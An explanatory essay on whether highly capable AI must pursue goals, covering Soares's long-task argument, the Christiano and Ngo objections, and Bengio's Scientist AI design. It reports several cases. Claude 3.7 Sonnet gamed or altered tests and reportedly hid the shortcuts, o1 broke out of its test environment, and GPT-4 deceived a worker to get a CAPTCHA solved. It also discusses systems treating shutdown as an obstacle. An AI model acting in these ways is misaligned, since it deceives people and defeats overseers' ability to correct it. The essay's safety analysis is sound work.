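# Can AI be highly capable without pursuing goals?

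## What capability and goal-directedness mean, and why a weak system is easy to make safe

Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm, have long disagreed about whether a system can do very difficult things without pursuing goals. Some hold that a system capable of difficult work will also pursue goals. Others think developers could build a system that predicts and explains extremely well without trying to bring about any particular outcome. Still others treat goal pursuit as something designers can increase or reduce.

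Whether AI can be highly capable without pursuing goals matters because a leading argument for catastrophic risk from AI depends on it. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey for philosophers by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, calls that argument the Problem of Power-Seeking. On this argument, AI systems with goals would find money, computing power and continued operation useful for reaching them. They might acquire these things on a large scale and come into conflict with people in the process. The survey notes that the argument assumes AI systems will have goals of some kind, and suggests that this assumption may need more scrutiny than it has had.

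Nobody disputes that a program that does nothing, or only adds numbers, cannot take over anything. Anyone who wanted only safety could switch the machines off. Safety is harder to achieve when people also want the system to design a drug or run a research programme, because planning, programming and persuasion are useful for such work but would also make an uncontrolled system dangerous. Anyone assessing a proposal for safe AI therefore has to ask how much the system could still do.

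### Two separate properties

Capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks a system can complete, whatever it is inclined to do. It doesn't require consciousness or humanlike desires. Bales and colleagues don't require them either, and suggest the word "supercapability" for great skill at tasks that help in gaining power, which is what matters to the risk argument.

Goal-directedness is the tendency to reach the same outcome from many starting points and despite obstacles. An observer can test for it by changing the starting conditions, adding obstacles and watching where the system ends up. It is a matter of degree and does not imply that the system has feelings. A thermostat has a little of it. It runs the heating until the room reaches the set temperature, whether the room starts at 12 degrees or 17, and even if somebody opens a window. But if somebody cuts the wire to the boiler,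 the thermostat cannot work around the problem.

Since the two properties have separate definitions, they give four combinations.

| | Little goal-directedness | Marked goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|
| **Low capability** | A calculator-like program that adds the numbers it receives | A thermostat that brings a room back to 20 degrees |
| **High capability** | A program that predicts the folded shape of a protein from its sequence | A software agent that works for days on a large program, fixing whatever breaks |

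The disputed cell is the bottom-left one, high capability with little goal-directedness. Protein-structure predictors belong there, since they do something no unaided biologist can do, but their range is narrow. People disagree about whether a system in that cell could have the range of a good human researcher, including the ability to carry out long-horizon tasks, which need many dependent steps and correction along the way.

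### How developers build present systems

Most of the systems at issue today are large language models, which produce text piece by piece. Developers begin with pretraining, in which an automatic procedure adjusts the model until it predicts human-made text well. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model at this stage as having no goals, though it can imitate people who do. When a prompt suggests a certain kind of person, the model produces text that person would plausibly write, and the text reflects that person's aims.

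Reinforcement learning usually follows. The system attempts a task and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer does not specify how to do the task, and the score may not match what the developer had in mind. Bales and colleagues describe a system trained on a boat-racing game with in-game points as its reward. It learned to steer in circles collecting points and never won the race.

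Developers put a scaffold around the finished model. This is ordinary code that calls the model repeatedly and connects it to tools such as a web browser or a command line. The code carries out each step the model proposes, feeds back the result and prompts it for the next one. Bengio and colleagues observe that a scaffold can produce goal-directed behaviour even from a model that has only been pretrained. The code writes the goal into the prompt at every turn, and the model continues the text as a person with that goal presumably would.

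An instrumental goal is something sought because it helps with many other goals. Bales and colleagues give the example of an AI system whose only goal is to prove theorems. Money would help it pay for research assistants and for computers to search through possible proofs. There are exceptions, since a system with the goal of doing nothing gains little from money. Philosophers also disagree about what belongs on the usual list of instrumental goals. Peter Salib, for instance, doubts that self-improvement does, because an AI might be unable to control the goals of its improved successor and so might avoid creating one.

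### Affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence

An agent is a system that chooses actions for their effects on the world. Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three parts, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree.

Affordances are the actions open to a system, which determine how much it can change. For example, a person with locked-in syndrome, who is fully conscious but almost completely paralysed, can have high intelligence with no affordances. Internet access gives an AI many affordances, since a person can now run an organisation from a keyboard.

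Goal-directedness, in their usage, is a preference for one outcome over another when all else is equal. A chess program has it because it favours winning over losing. A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, lacks it if training rewards only accurate probabilities, but if its developers give one category double weight, they have built in a preference. This standard is stricter than the behavioural one above. The double-weighted classifier has a bias but hardly a goal by the behavioural standard, because it does nothing to bring about its favoured answer when something prevents it. The stricter standard suits their aim of keeping goals out of a design from the beginning.

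Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and use it, which includes reasoning.

Bengio and colleagues claim that a system needs all three ingredients to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would deal with most kinds of loss of human control. A weak system such as the calculator is easy to make safe because it has next to no intelligence in this sense, and the other ingredients do little harm without it. But it also lacks nearly everything that people want from AI. A less drastic option is to limit a system's intelligence to one field, such as driving or medical imaging. Bengio and colleagues think such narrow agents might be safe enough to operate, though several of them could collude.

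Restricting a system's affordances, or its means of acting on the world, does not reduce its intelligence. But it is hard to do completely, because a system on an isolated computer can still influence the operators who read its output. Removing goal-directedness would reduce usefulness the least, if developers can do it. Bengio's proposal for a highly capable predictor, Scientist AI, relies mainly on this approach.

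The main question is whether enough intelligence brings goal-directedness with it. If it does, nobody can remove the goal-directedness and keep the intelligence. How we define intelligence can settle this question by accident. Bales and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines intelligence as skill at finding the best means to an end. This definition implies that a highly intelligent system is good at planning, but not that it has ends of its own. It could plan towards whatever target a user names and keep none between requests.

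### Karnofsky's proposal of tool AI

The modern form of the dispute goes back to May 2012, when Holden Karnofsky explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-directed, would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) objected, among other things, that the institute assumed a very advanced AI would be an agent. He thought it could be a tool, an AI that gives information or plans and leaves every action to people.

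Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which considers many routes, scores them for distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Nothing in the program would lead it to trick anyone into driving a particular way. As Karnofsky described them, tools and agents both calculate which action would do most to raise some quantity, given a fixed body of data. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool reports it, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. Programmers can choose to build a tool wherever they can separate the calculation from the step that follows it. He distinguished a tool from an "oracle" locked in a box, which in the discussions he had read was an agent with its own aims that people tried to contain.

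Karnofsky expected three replies. The first was that advanced AI would come from programs rewriting their own code, and that this process must end in an agent. He answered that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement, stop, and yield a better tool. The second was that a tool would have to go out and gather data. He answered that it could treat its existing data as fixed and openly recommend what else people should collect. The third, which some people had already put to him, was that competitors would build agents anyway to gain power quickly. He did not deny this, but argued that programmers so reckless would be unlikely to apply the institute's safety theory either, so the remedy was security measures against launching such systems.

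Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and conceded that his organisation had not written a clear answer to the point about tools. He and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had published replies by September.

Karnofsky's second step is still separable in one respect. A language model only produces text, and the scaffold executes it, so a developer who removes the scaffold has something much like his tool. But Karnofsky could not foresee that developers would produce the first step through training rather than write it line by line. If that training rewarded answers for what they led people to do, displaying an answer could itself become a way of acting on the user. Karnofsky allowed that some routes to advanced AI might rule out a tool mode, such as a "black box" copy of a human mind. He added that most such routes would also defeat the institute's approach.

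### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that capable systems pursue goals may mean that such systems must do so, that they usually will, or that someone will build them to do so. Different evidence is relevant to each of these claims.

The logical claim is that doing difficult things over a long time is a form of goal pursuit, because any system that repeatedly reaches a distant result despite surprises already meets the definition. One clear counterexample would refute this claim. It also risks being true only by definition and proving little, since a system may pursue its current task with great persistence and have no aim that outlasts the task. The argument for catastrophic risk requires goals that last longer or are wider in scope.

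A weaker claim is that training a system to do complicated work may produce one that pursues goals, even if its developers didn't intend it, because goals are useful for such work. Bales and colleagues trace this reasoning to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, among others. They also describe a small experiment in which a learned tendency persisted where it was no longer useful. A system trained to gather virtual apples and avoid monsters learned to pick up shields, and it kept picking them up in places that had no monsters. Because the claim is about what usually happens, a few exceptions don't refute it, and testing it requires measurements across many systems. Bales and colleagues report that Eric Drexler rejects the conclusion and argues that advanced AI without goals in the relevant sense is both possible and desirable.

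The claim about incentives does not depend on the other two. Even if goal-free systems could do everything people need, people might still build agents because agents sell well or help win wars. Bengio and colleagues think that competition between companies and between countries is already selecting for more autonomous systems. If incentives are the problem, better engineering will not be enough without regulation and agreements between states.

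None of these claims follows from Bostrom's Orthogonality Thesis, which often appears alongside them. The thesis is that almost any final goal can be combined with any level of intelligence. Bales and colleagues point out that this assumes the system has goals, so it is no evidence that a capable system will have any.

### How long a task AI systems can now complete

All three claims concern systems that do long and difficult work. The usual measure of that ability is the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers first estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, mostly by paying professionals to do it. They then run the AI system on the same tasks and fit a curve relating its chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives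 a 50% chance of success.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a system runs unattended. GPT-5, an OpenAI model of August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR's idea of a very long task is something like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that can be understood only in light of earlier attempts. A thousand separate one-hour problems would not count as a thousand-hour task.

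On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. The chart has since carried the notice "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." One reason is that the suite has few long tasks. Of the 228 tasks in the version METR (2026) introduced in January, 31 take a person eight hours or more. With so few long tasks, choices in the analysis begin to affect the results. In March METR (2026) explained that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones. The May value is best read as a lower bound, because the suite is nearly too easy to measure the strongest models.

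METR's time horizon measures capability but not goal-directedness. METR tests each model inside a scaffold that gives it tools and keeps it working on an assigned task, so every recent result comes from a system set up as an agent. These results don't show how well a system without goals would do.

The tasks are also better defined than most work, with clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check. They are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) that this selection of tasks greatly exaggerates AI progress. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real tasks that its models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolating METR's chart would suggest.

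METR itself has moved towards longer and less tidy tasks. According to its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In one of the new tasks, models had to design evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026, relaying a report in MIT Technology Review). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, while some other capabilities continued to improve exponentially.

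## The view that hard tasks bring goals with them

By 2023 many people had used language models that had a great deal of knowledge but did not seem to want anything. Some of them asked when the researchers who had warned about AI agents would change their minds. Nate Soares replied in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that the models were also poor at long-horizon tasks, such as a new kind of large engineering project or a series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Karnofsky had declined to recommend when it had a different name. He claimed that the models' lack of wanting and their lack of long-range ability were more or less the same fact.

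If he is right, the reassurance will not last. A later reviewer of the post called the link a duality. Investors complain that AI cannot yet found and run a company, and people worried about safety are relieved that it does not pursue distant goals, but both groups are reacting to the same property. Developers are trying to satisfy the investors, and the more they succeed, the less reason the other group has for relief.

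### The argument from long tasks

Soares speaks of an AI "wanting" things in a "behaviorist sense", which is another term for goal-directedness. He borrows an example from his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky. Nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples. But if a blender spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start to talk about its goals.

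The argument begins with the observation that any long task in the real world runs into events nobody planned for. A planner cannot write down in advance what to do in each case, because the cases multiply too fast. If a project has 20 points at which events can go three ways, a complete plan needs 3²⁰ branches, or about 3.5 billion. Soares had made the same point in an earlier comment, which a reader quoted under the post. His example was biological research, where each result determines the next experiment and may force the researcher to rethink the subject. Nobody can do that rethinking in advance for every possible result. Even in chess, a program cannot list all its moves before the game starts and has to calculate again after each reply.

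To succeed, a system must therefore notice the surprise, find another route and return to its original target. If it switched to a new target after every setback, it would rarely finish what it began. Repeatedly returning to a target counts as wanting something in the behaviourist sense, so any system that reliably finishes long tasks already wants something. Soares concludes that AI succeeding at such tasks without wanting more than before would be a contradiction, "or at least an extreme surprise". He admits that his post is vague and that the point seems almost tautological to him. He also treats wanting as a matter of degree. A chess program has some of it, because it steers the board towards checkmate however its opponent plays.

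### A supplier fails in the fourth month

Suppose a city puts an AI system in charge of getting a pumping station built and running within nine months. The system orders equipment, books contractors and pays bills. In the fourth month the company making the pumps goes bankrupt.

If the system simply followed the original schedule, it would pour the foundations, send for the installers and end up with a building that has no pumps. To do better, it has to notice the problem, perhaps from an unanswered email or a missed shipment. Next it has to work out that without pumps in month six, the station won't be working in month nine. Then it has to look for other pumps. Another firm sells some, but they are wider and would mean redesigning the pipes. A neighbouring city might lend some old ones.

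Up to this point the system has only described the world. It starts steering when it chooses the wider pumps because they give the best chance of a working station by month nine. Two weeks later, the wider pumps turn out to need more electricity than the site has, and the system steers again by looking for a way to supply it. If the bankruptcy had been a strike or a flood instead, the system would have acted differently to reach the same result.

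A city engineer could do the steering instead, by reading the AI's list of options and making each choice herself. She would then supply the target, and the AI would be a tool in Karnofsky's sense. This works well for one bankruptcy, but if the project produces forty small surprises a day, she will either delay the project or start approving whatever the system recommends.

### Definitional and empirical premises

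Part of Soares's argument is true by definition. If a system reaches its target nine times in ten, obstacles that defeat it can arise in at most one case in ten, and it must get past all the others. One commenter on the post observed that a trivial claim has only trivial consequences, so an argument for danger needs further assumptions, which can be tested against evidence.

| Premise | Status | What would count against it |
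|---|---|---|
| A system that reliably reaches a target despite obstacles is goal-directed | Near-definitional | Only a different definition |
| Useful long tasks bring too many surprises for a fixed plan | Empirical, and hard to doubt for engineering or research | Long projects that succeed from a complete plan written at the start |
| The steering is in the trained model, and not in its instructions, its scaffold or its users | Empirical | Models that do long work only while something outside them restates the target |
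| Training for one hard task produces a general ability to get round obstacles | Empirical | Very capable systems that stay helpless outside their own field |
| The system's target differs from the one its developers intended | Empirical | Systems that keep to the intended target in new situations |
| The system treats correction by people as one more obstacle | Empirical | Persistent systems that accept new instructions and shutdown |

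A reader can accept the first two premises and still doubt all the rest.

### Which target, for how long, and who can change it

The argument that long tasks require wanting doesn't establish what the system will want. Soares makes a separate claim about this, which he says has even less argument behind it. He thinks a trained system is very unlikely to pursue exactly the goal its programmers intended and will more probably pursue a mix of things that went along with that goal in training. His evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and it produced people who wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, because these wants led to descendants in the ancestral environment. People later invented birth control, which showed that they had never been aiming at descendants as such.

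In the pumping station case, training might have rewarded the system for getting an inspector's signature, which normally means the station works. A system aiming for the signature would behave just like one aiming for a working station until it found an easier way to get the signature.

Something similar has happened in programming. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites Anthropic's account of its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the model had to write code that passed certain tests, it occasionally wrote code that just returned the expected answers, or changed the tests. Some users reported that it hid these shortcuts in other files. Neither Anthropic nor the users had asked for this.

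Yudkowsky and Soares hold that AIs tend to become "more driven" as developers train them to be more effective, and that longer tasks need more initiative. The supplement also mentions OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and GPT-4, which told a worker it had a vision impairment to get him to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block bots. These cases show models getting around obstacles in ways nobody had specified. Each happened within a single assignment, so they are weak evidence that models have goals that outlast an assignment.

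A system can pursue a task's target tenaciously and drop it when the task is over, as people often do. Another commenter on Soares's post compared many human wants to an apple-pie business in a well-run economy, which forms when pies are profitable and dissolves when they aren't, without fighting for its own survival. Someone replied that the owners of such a business usually want money or status, and that those wants do persist. An AI's goal of finishing the pumping station may likewise be its only goal, or it may serve a longer-lived one, such as scoring well. An observer couldn't tell which by watching the system build one station.

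Whether people can change a system's goal is a separate question. Soares imagines a system that has become expert at overcoming obstacles to its plans. In this scenario, if its makers discover that it has the wrong goal and try to shut it down, they are just another obstacle. This conclusion depends on what the goal is. Suppose the city cancels the pumping station in month seven, and two equally persistent systems, both of which satisfy the behavioural definition, have been working on it. The one whose goal is a running station has a reason to get round the cancellation, while the one whose goal is to carry out the city's current instructions has a reason to stop work.

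The reviewer who described the duality suggested three ways to avoid disaster. An AI that pursues distant goals might also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to put integrity first when the two conflict. Its makers could design its goal so that turning against them never looks attractive to it, even in new situations. Or people could keep humans in the loop and choose not to build systems that pursue distant goals on their own. The reviewer saw difficulties with all three and complained that Soares had not engaged with any of them.

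### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in a comment on the post that answering questions about how to reach an outcome is different from wanting it. A system that is good at saying which action would maximise some quantity X will answer just as well if somebody asks about Y instead. The adviser that tells the city how to finish its pumping station could equally tell a saboteur how to delay it. Both answers rely on the same skill at working out which actions lead to which results.

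Christiano agreed that language models, when asked how to reach a goal, already propose methods that adapt to obstacles. But in that sense of wanting, anyone can change what the system wants by changing the prompt, whereas arguments for catastrophic risk depend on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants. He thought the post first defined wanting so that any AI that succeeds at long tasks must want things, then switched to a different meaning by drawing conclusions that hold only for wants people can't control.

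Defenders of Soares answered objections of this kind in several ways. When another commenter remarked that a person can come up with plans for destroying the world without wanting to destroy it, one defender replied that this changed the question. Soares had denied only that a system could achieve X without wanting anything at all, so the system need not want X in particular. The defender thought a system good enough at hard and varied questions would probably have some goal, though perhaps not the goal of answering them.

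Another answer also relied on the 3.5 billion branches. An adviser cannot provide a complete plan for a long project, so people have to keep giving it new observations and following its recommendations. Soares thinks calling such a system an oracle gives only false comfort, because its ongoing recommendations steer the project.

A critic replied that people could ask again at each step, and that it was unclear whether such a system would want the distant outcome or only want to give a good answer now. The critic imagined an AI working towards a six-month objective while a person occasionally reviews an hour of its actions and rates how promising they look. Training on those ratings would reward the AI for pleasing the reviewer, rather than for reaching the objective by any means available. The critic thought this would probably be less dangerous, but did not say how much performance would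 be lost. Companies seem to work similarly, carrying out long projects through employees who mostly want to satisfy their managers. When someone pointed out that this is still wanting, the critic agreed, but said that it need not be long-run wanting and that the time span of a want matters a great deal to how dangerous it is.

The most direct reply to Christiano came from a commenter who argued that a want set by the prompt is still a want. The commenter agreed that an AI would be very safe if people could see and set its wants. But Soares had claimed that long-task ability correlates with wanting, and had not said in his title that the wanting would be hidden or uncontrollable. The commenter proposed settling whether the correlation held before arguing about control, and doubted that control would stay as easy once developers used a lot of reinforcement learning.

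This reply defends Soares's claim by weakening it. If wanting includes doing what the prompt says, then systems that can do long tasks do want things, but that alone is no reason for alarm. The argument for danger then depends on what training does to the model. Christiano was closer to Soares on this than the exchange suggests, because he also expected more powerful systems to be more likely to want things. He thought this would come from training that rewards a system across a wide variety of situations, which might lead it to want the reward itself or something that reliably comes with it. He did not think the length of the tasks had much to do with it.

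Christiano also asked Soares to name a task that AI couldn't do until it wanted things. He suspected the answer would be something like going to the Moon, and that Soares would still be writing such posts after AI had made research ten times faster. A reader offered a test that Soares had proposed elsewhere, in which researchers would train a model only on material from before 1990, ask it what superintelligent machines should do, and see whether it reached certain ideas that people had later. But this tests original thought, and a model could pass or fail without revealing much about its goals.

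One critic of the post predicted that AIs could do long tasks, such as writing books with foreshadowing, without goal-directedness that carries over from one situation to another. A chess program, for example, plays relentlessly to win but does nothing if somebody tips over the board. The critic gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AIs would write novels that readers preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop. If that happened, the critic was 85% confident that systems "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it, and expected most real-world agency to come from scaffolds. Others objected that the two sides mostly disagreed about whether such systems would be tool-like, and nobody had said how to measure that. The date could therefore pass without settling the part of the forecast that concerned goals.

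### Ngo's objections and Yudkowsky's answers

Two years before Soares's post, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo debated whether training for hard intellectual work would produce a system that can pursue outcomes in the world. They talked online on 5 and 8 September 2021, with Soares as moderator. Ngo was the more optimistic of the two. Yudkowsky later asked readers not to present any one of his replies as his main argument, because he had been responding to Ngo's particular doubts.

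Ngo thought that a system trained mostly to predict would by default lack much of the machinery people use to pursue goals, and could understand the world better than any human while being much less of an agent. His example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do a range of reasoning tasks but showed little agency. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 worked from a vast number of memorised shallow patterns, and he doubted that making such models larger would lead to general intelligence. GPT-3 is weak evidence for either view. It couldn't stay coherent over long tasks, so we can't infer from it whether a system that could would also lack goals.

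Yudkowsky argued by analogy that a system trained to be very good at driving red cars would also be able to drive blue ones, because the two skills have so much in common. He thought that solving hard scientific problems and steering the world were related in the same way. He accepted that engineers might in principle build a system that could drive only red cars, but he expected the first good driver of red cars that ordinary training produced to drive blue cars too. His claim is therefore an empirical one about what training finds first. The analogy illustrates the claim but doesn't support it, because it assumes that understanding and steering are as closely related as driving red and blue cars, which Ngo doubted. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had had little success in explaining what understanding and steering have in common.

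Yudkowsky cited evidence from evolution. Natural selection favoured people who were good at chipping flint handaxes and outwitting rivals, and the same brains later built nuclear power plants, though selection had never rewarded that. Ngo argued from human history that people evolved while struggling to survive and competing for power, and that each generation had to learn almost everything afresh, which favoured flexible, driven learners. A network trained on mathematics has no such history. He concluded that an AI as good at science as Einstein should be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky agreed in a broad sense, but replied that people who do not see what the two abilities have in common will overestimate how far they can improve one without getting the other.

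Later that month, *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* started from the fact that systems far less general than people had expected to need have solved several of AI's "grand challenges", including chess. This supports Ngo's view for tasks with fixed rules and a clear score. It is weaker evidence about projects like the pumping station, where part of the difficulty is dealing with unforeseen events.

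Yudkowsky conceded the most about mathematics. Ngo suggested that an AI trained to prove theorems could become far better than any human without goals about the real world. Yudkowsky replied that human mathematicians do pursue goals, since they prove smaller results on the way to larger ones, but that a simple outer search program might direct this process. He thought a superhuman theorem-prover that was not an agent would plausibly be much easier to build than the systems he feared. He would not extend this to science in general, which requires hypotheses about the real world and usually a choice of experiments.

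Ngo also proposed training AIs only on short tasks. An AI that had learned to run experiments lasting hours or days might lose track of what it was doing after a week or a month, because it had not been trained in long-term memory. Yudkowsky already counted such limits among useful precautions, but he did not think that all of those precautions together would make a system safe. Information can leak past the limit through anything the system has stored. The system may also keep working beyond the length it was trained on. Yudkowsky recalled a language model trained on stretches of about 380 tokens, or pieces of text, that went on to handle about 4,000. Ngo said that a tenfold increase did not surprise him. Ngo's proposal also gives up the long tasks that Soares's argument is about, unless people combine many short pieces of work.

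Ngo also suggested obedience as an aim. He saw no reason why an AI rewarded for obedience over a great deal of data should be less likely to acquire that aim than the aim of producing some outcome. Yudkowsky replied that because the world is complicated, even a simple goal calls for complicated behaviour, and a rulebook would need an enormous number of rules of the form "if you observe this, do that" to do as well as a person with a goal. Ngo accepted this and withdrew the broader version of his claim. But this is a weaker objection to obedience than to rulebooks, because an obedient system can still search for ways to carry out its instructions. Yudkowsky's other reply, which applies directly to obedience, was that strong training for one thing tends to produce things that merely correlate with it, as natural selection did with people.

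On the second day, Ngo asked about a planner that never acts and only writes its plans down for people to read. Yudkowsky asked how it would choose which plans to show them. If training had rewarded plans that people approved, the planner would be searching for whatever gets approval. If training had somehow rewarded exactly what the developers wanted, its plans would still be ways of bringing about a chosen result. He likened a planning system that does not aim at consequences to "nonwet water". In his view, the danger comes from how hard the plan is to find, and who carries it out makes little difference.

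Ngo then distinguished two kinds of planner. One works out how to achieve a given goal in a described situation, which may be imaginary. The other tries to achieve its own goals in its actual situation. Yudkowsky agreed that the first kind was a coherent thing to build and would be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. He doubted that training on imaginary problems would reliably produce a system concerned only with imaginary problems. Even if it did, somebody could describe the real world to it as the next problem and use a single line of code to connect its answer to machinery.

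## The view that a capable predictor can be built without goals

In 2021 Ngo suspected that a system trained mostly to predict could understand the world without trying to change it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has since designed such a system, called Scientist AI, and founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it. Its central component is a predictor that outputs probabilities or descriptions, and its developers never select the predictor for the effects of those outputs. Robert Wiblin, who has interviewed Bengio about the design, compares it to a weather model, which has no preference about the weather.

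In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues divided the system into a world model, which generates theories to explain observations, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. The inference machine keeps no memory between questions. They wanted the system to help human scientists, to check the actions of less trustworthy AI agents, and eventually to help people build smarter systems safely.

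The proposal contained no equations, but in July 2026 Bengio, Richardson and colleagues supplied the mathematics in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. By "disinterested" they mean that the predictor has no preference about the outcomes its answers bring about. They attribute unintended goals to training an AI to imitate people and rewarding it for outcomes, and they try to avoid both.

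### Relabelling the text

A language model learns to imitate the people who wrote its training text. Bengio and colleagues want their predictor to treat the same text as evidence about those people.

The first stage of the pipeline therefore sorts every record into facts and "communication acts". Facts are direct measurements, the outputs of programs that someone has run, and proven mathematical statements. Everything else is a communication act, a record that a certain source said something at a certain time and place. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024 as an example of a fact. A statement that the world will warm by at least 1.5°C by 2035 is recorded only as a claim someone made.

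The Flat Earth Society's FAQ, for instance, states that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. The relabelled data records as fact that the society wrote this in 2025, and the predictor can learn from that fact without treating the claim as true.

Bengio and colleagues set out what this sorting must achieve, but nobody has yet worked out an algorithm for it. The sorting may be harder than the examples suggest, because most measurements also reach a dataset through somebody's report. A program would have to decide whether to treat a table of temperatures as measurements or only as claims about measurements.

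### Estimating whether a claim is true

Developers then train the predictor, which Bengio and colleagues call Q. It receives a statement, usually with some context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. In LawZero's example, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and Q might return 0.05. A language model also calculates probabilities, but for the next piece of text.

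Q's target is the Bayesian posterior. Calculating it exactly would require giving every possible theory of the world a starting probability, higher for simpler theories, and then adjusting that probability according to how well the theory explains the data. Nobody can do this for all theories, so training only brings Q closer to the target.

Outside mathematics and science, Q's training data consist mostly of claims and rarely show whether a claim was true. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that whenever a record shows somebody claiming X, training must include "X is true" as a possible explanation for the claim. Training then adjusts the probability of X according to how well X accounts for all the related records.

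Suppose Q gives a new drug a 20% chance of lowering blood pressure, and the manufacturer then announces that it does. If manufacturers nearly always announce this, whether or not the drug works, the announcement barely changes the probability. An independent hospital then reports the same result. If hospitals report success for 80% of the drugs that work and 10% of those that don't, the probability rises from 20% to about 67%. A system that only imitated people would instead learn from both reports that people say the drug works.

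A second component, the Explainer, helps with harder questions by suggesting intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. Q estimates the probability of each, and the system averages the results over several sets of suggestions. People can read the statements to see what the answer depends on.

Bengio and colleagues call Q's answers honest in the limited sense that they depend on the data and the starting probabilities, not on what they will lead people to do. The answers can still be wrong. It is also uncertain whether Q will interpret "X is true" as people intend in subjects where the data contain almost no direct facts. Bengio and colleagues assume that it will, and suggest testing this by comparing its answers about "X is true" with its answers about "somebody said X", and by checking that paraphrasing or translating a question doesn't change the answer.

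Soares would expect a system without goals to be weak, so a Q much weaker than a language model would not answer him. Bengio and colleagues argue that relabelling only adds information to the text, so a predictor close to its target could in principle reproduce a language model's next-word predictions. They have not verified this by experiment, and the argument doesn't establish how much such a predictor would cost. In the long-term design, developers would have to train Q from scratch, because an existing language model would already have learned to imitate people.

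### Deciding what to release

Users interact with Q only through a scaffold, which passes it questions and determines how its answers are used. The scaffold includes a guardrail that uses Q to forecast harm.

LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether steps X, Y and Z would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. Q estimates a 55% chance. Before releasing that number, the scaffold checks how likely a harmful event is if the user receives the answer and how likely it is if the user doesn't. The first probability is 30%, which is far too high for a deadly toxin, so the user gets a symbol meaning "no prediction".

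The formal rule compares log-odds, defined as ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, releasing the answer would raise the log-odds by about 3.7. The scaffold withholds the answer whenever the rise reaches a threshold that the designers chose. A 2025 theoretical result shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some harmful requests can get past any filter that has much less computing power than the model it protects.

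Publishing a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if its depositors stay calm. If Q publishes a forecast of 5%, they stay calm and the forecast is right. If Q publishes 90%, they all withdraw their money, the bank probably fails, and that forecast is right too. Accuracy alone therefore cannot determine which forecast to publish. Bengio and colleagues leave such choices to the scaffold, which must follow written rules that people can inspect, for example a rule to prefer the forecast that leads to less harm.

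The guardrail is only as trustworthy as Q. If Q systematically underestimated the harm from its own answers, the scaffold would release them.

### Consequence-invariance

A forecaster who can affect events can be right either by predicting them accurately or by making the prediction come true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer on the Brazilian team who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then deliberately plays badly. A predictor could learn to do something similar if training rewarded it for forecasts that came true after their release.

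Consequence-invariance is the requirement that training never favour a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired consequences of releasing its answers. In the 2026 paper, this requirement applies to the score that training tries to improve, the rule for adjusting the network and the choice among saved versions.

This requirement forbids reinforcement learning in which the reward depends on what happens in the world after the system answers. A developer could not, for example, reward Q for a rise in a company's profits after the company took Q's advice. The requirement also forbids the usual method of turning a language model into an assistant, in which people rate its answers and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. This is because a rating is an effect that the answer had on somebody. A company can also break the rule without reinforcement learning, by keeping the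 version its customers liked best or the version whose forecasts proved most accurate after release.

Training may still score Q on how well it explains a fixed set of data. It may also teach Q to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. If developers later record what happened, they can relabel those records like any others and use them in a new training run.

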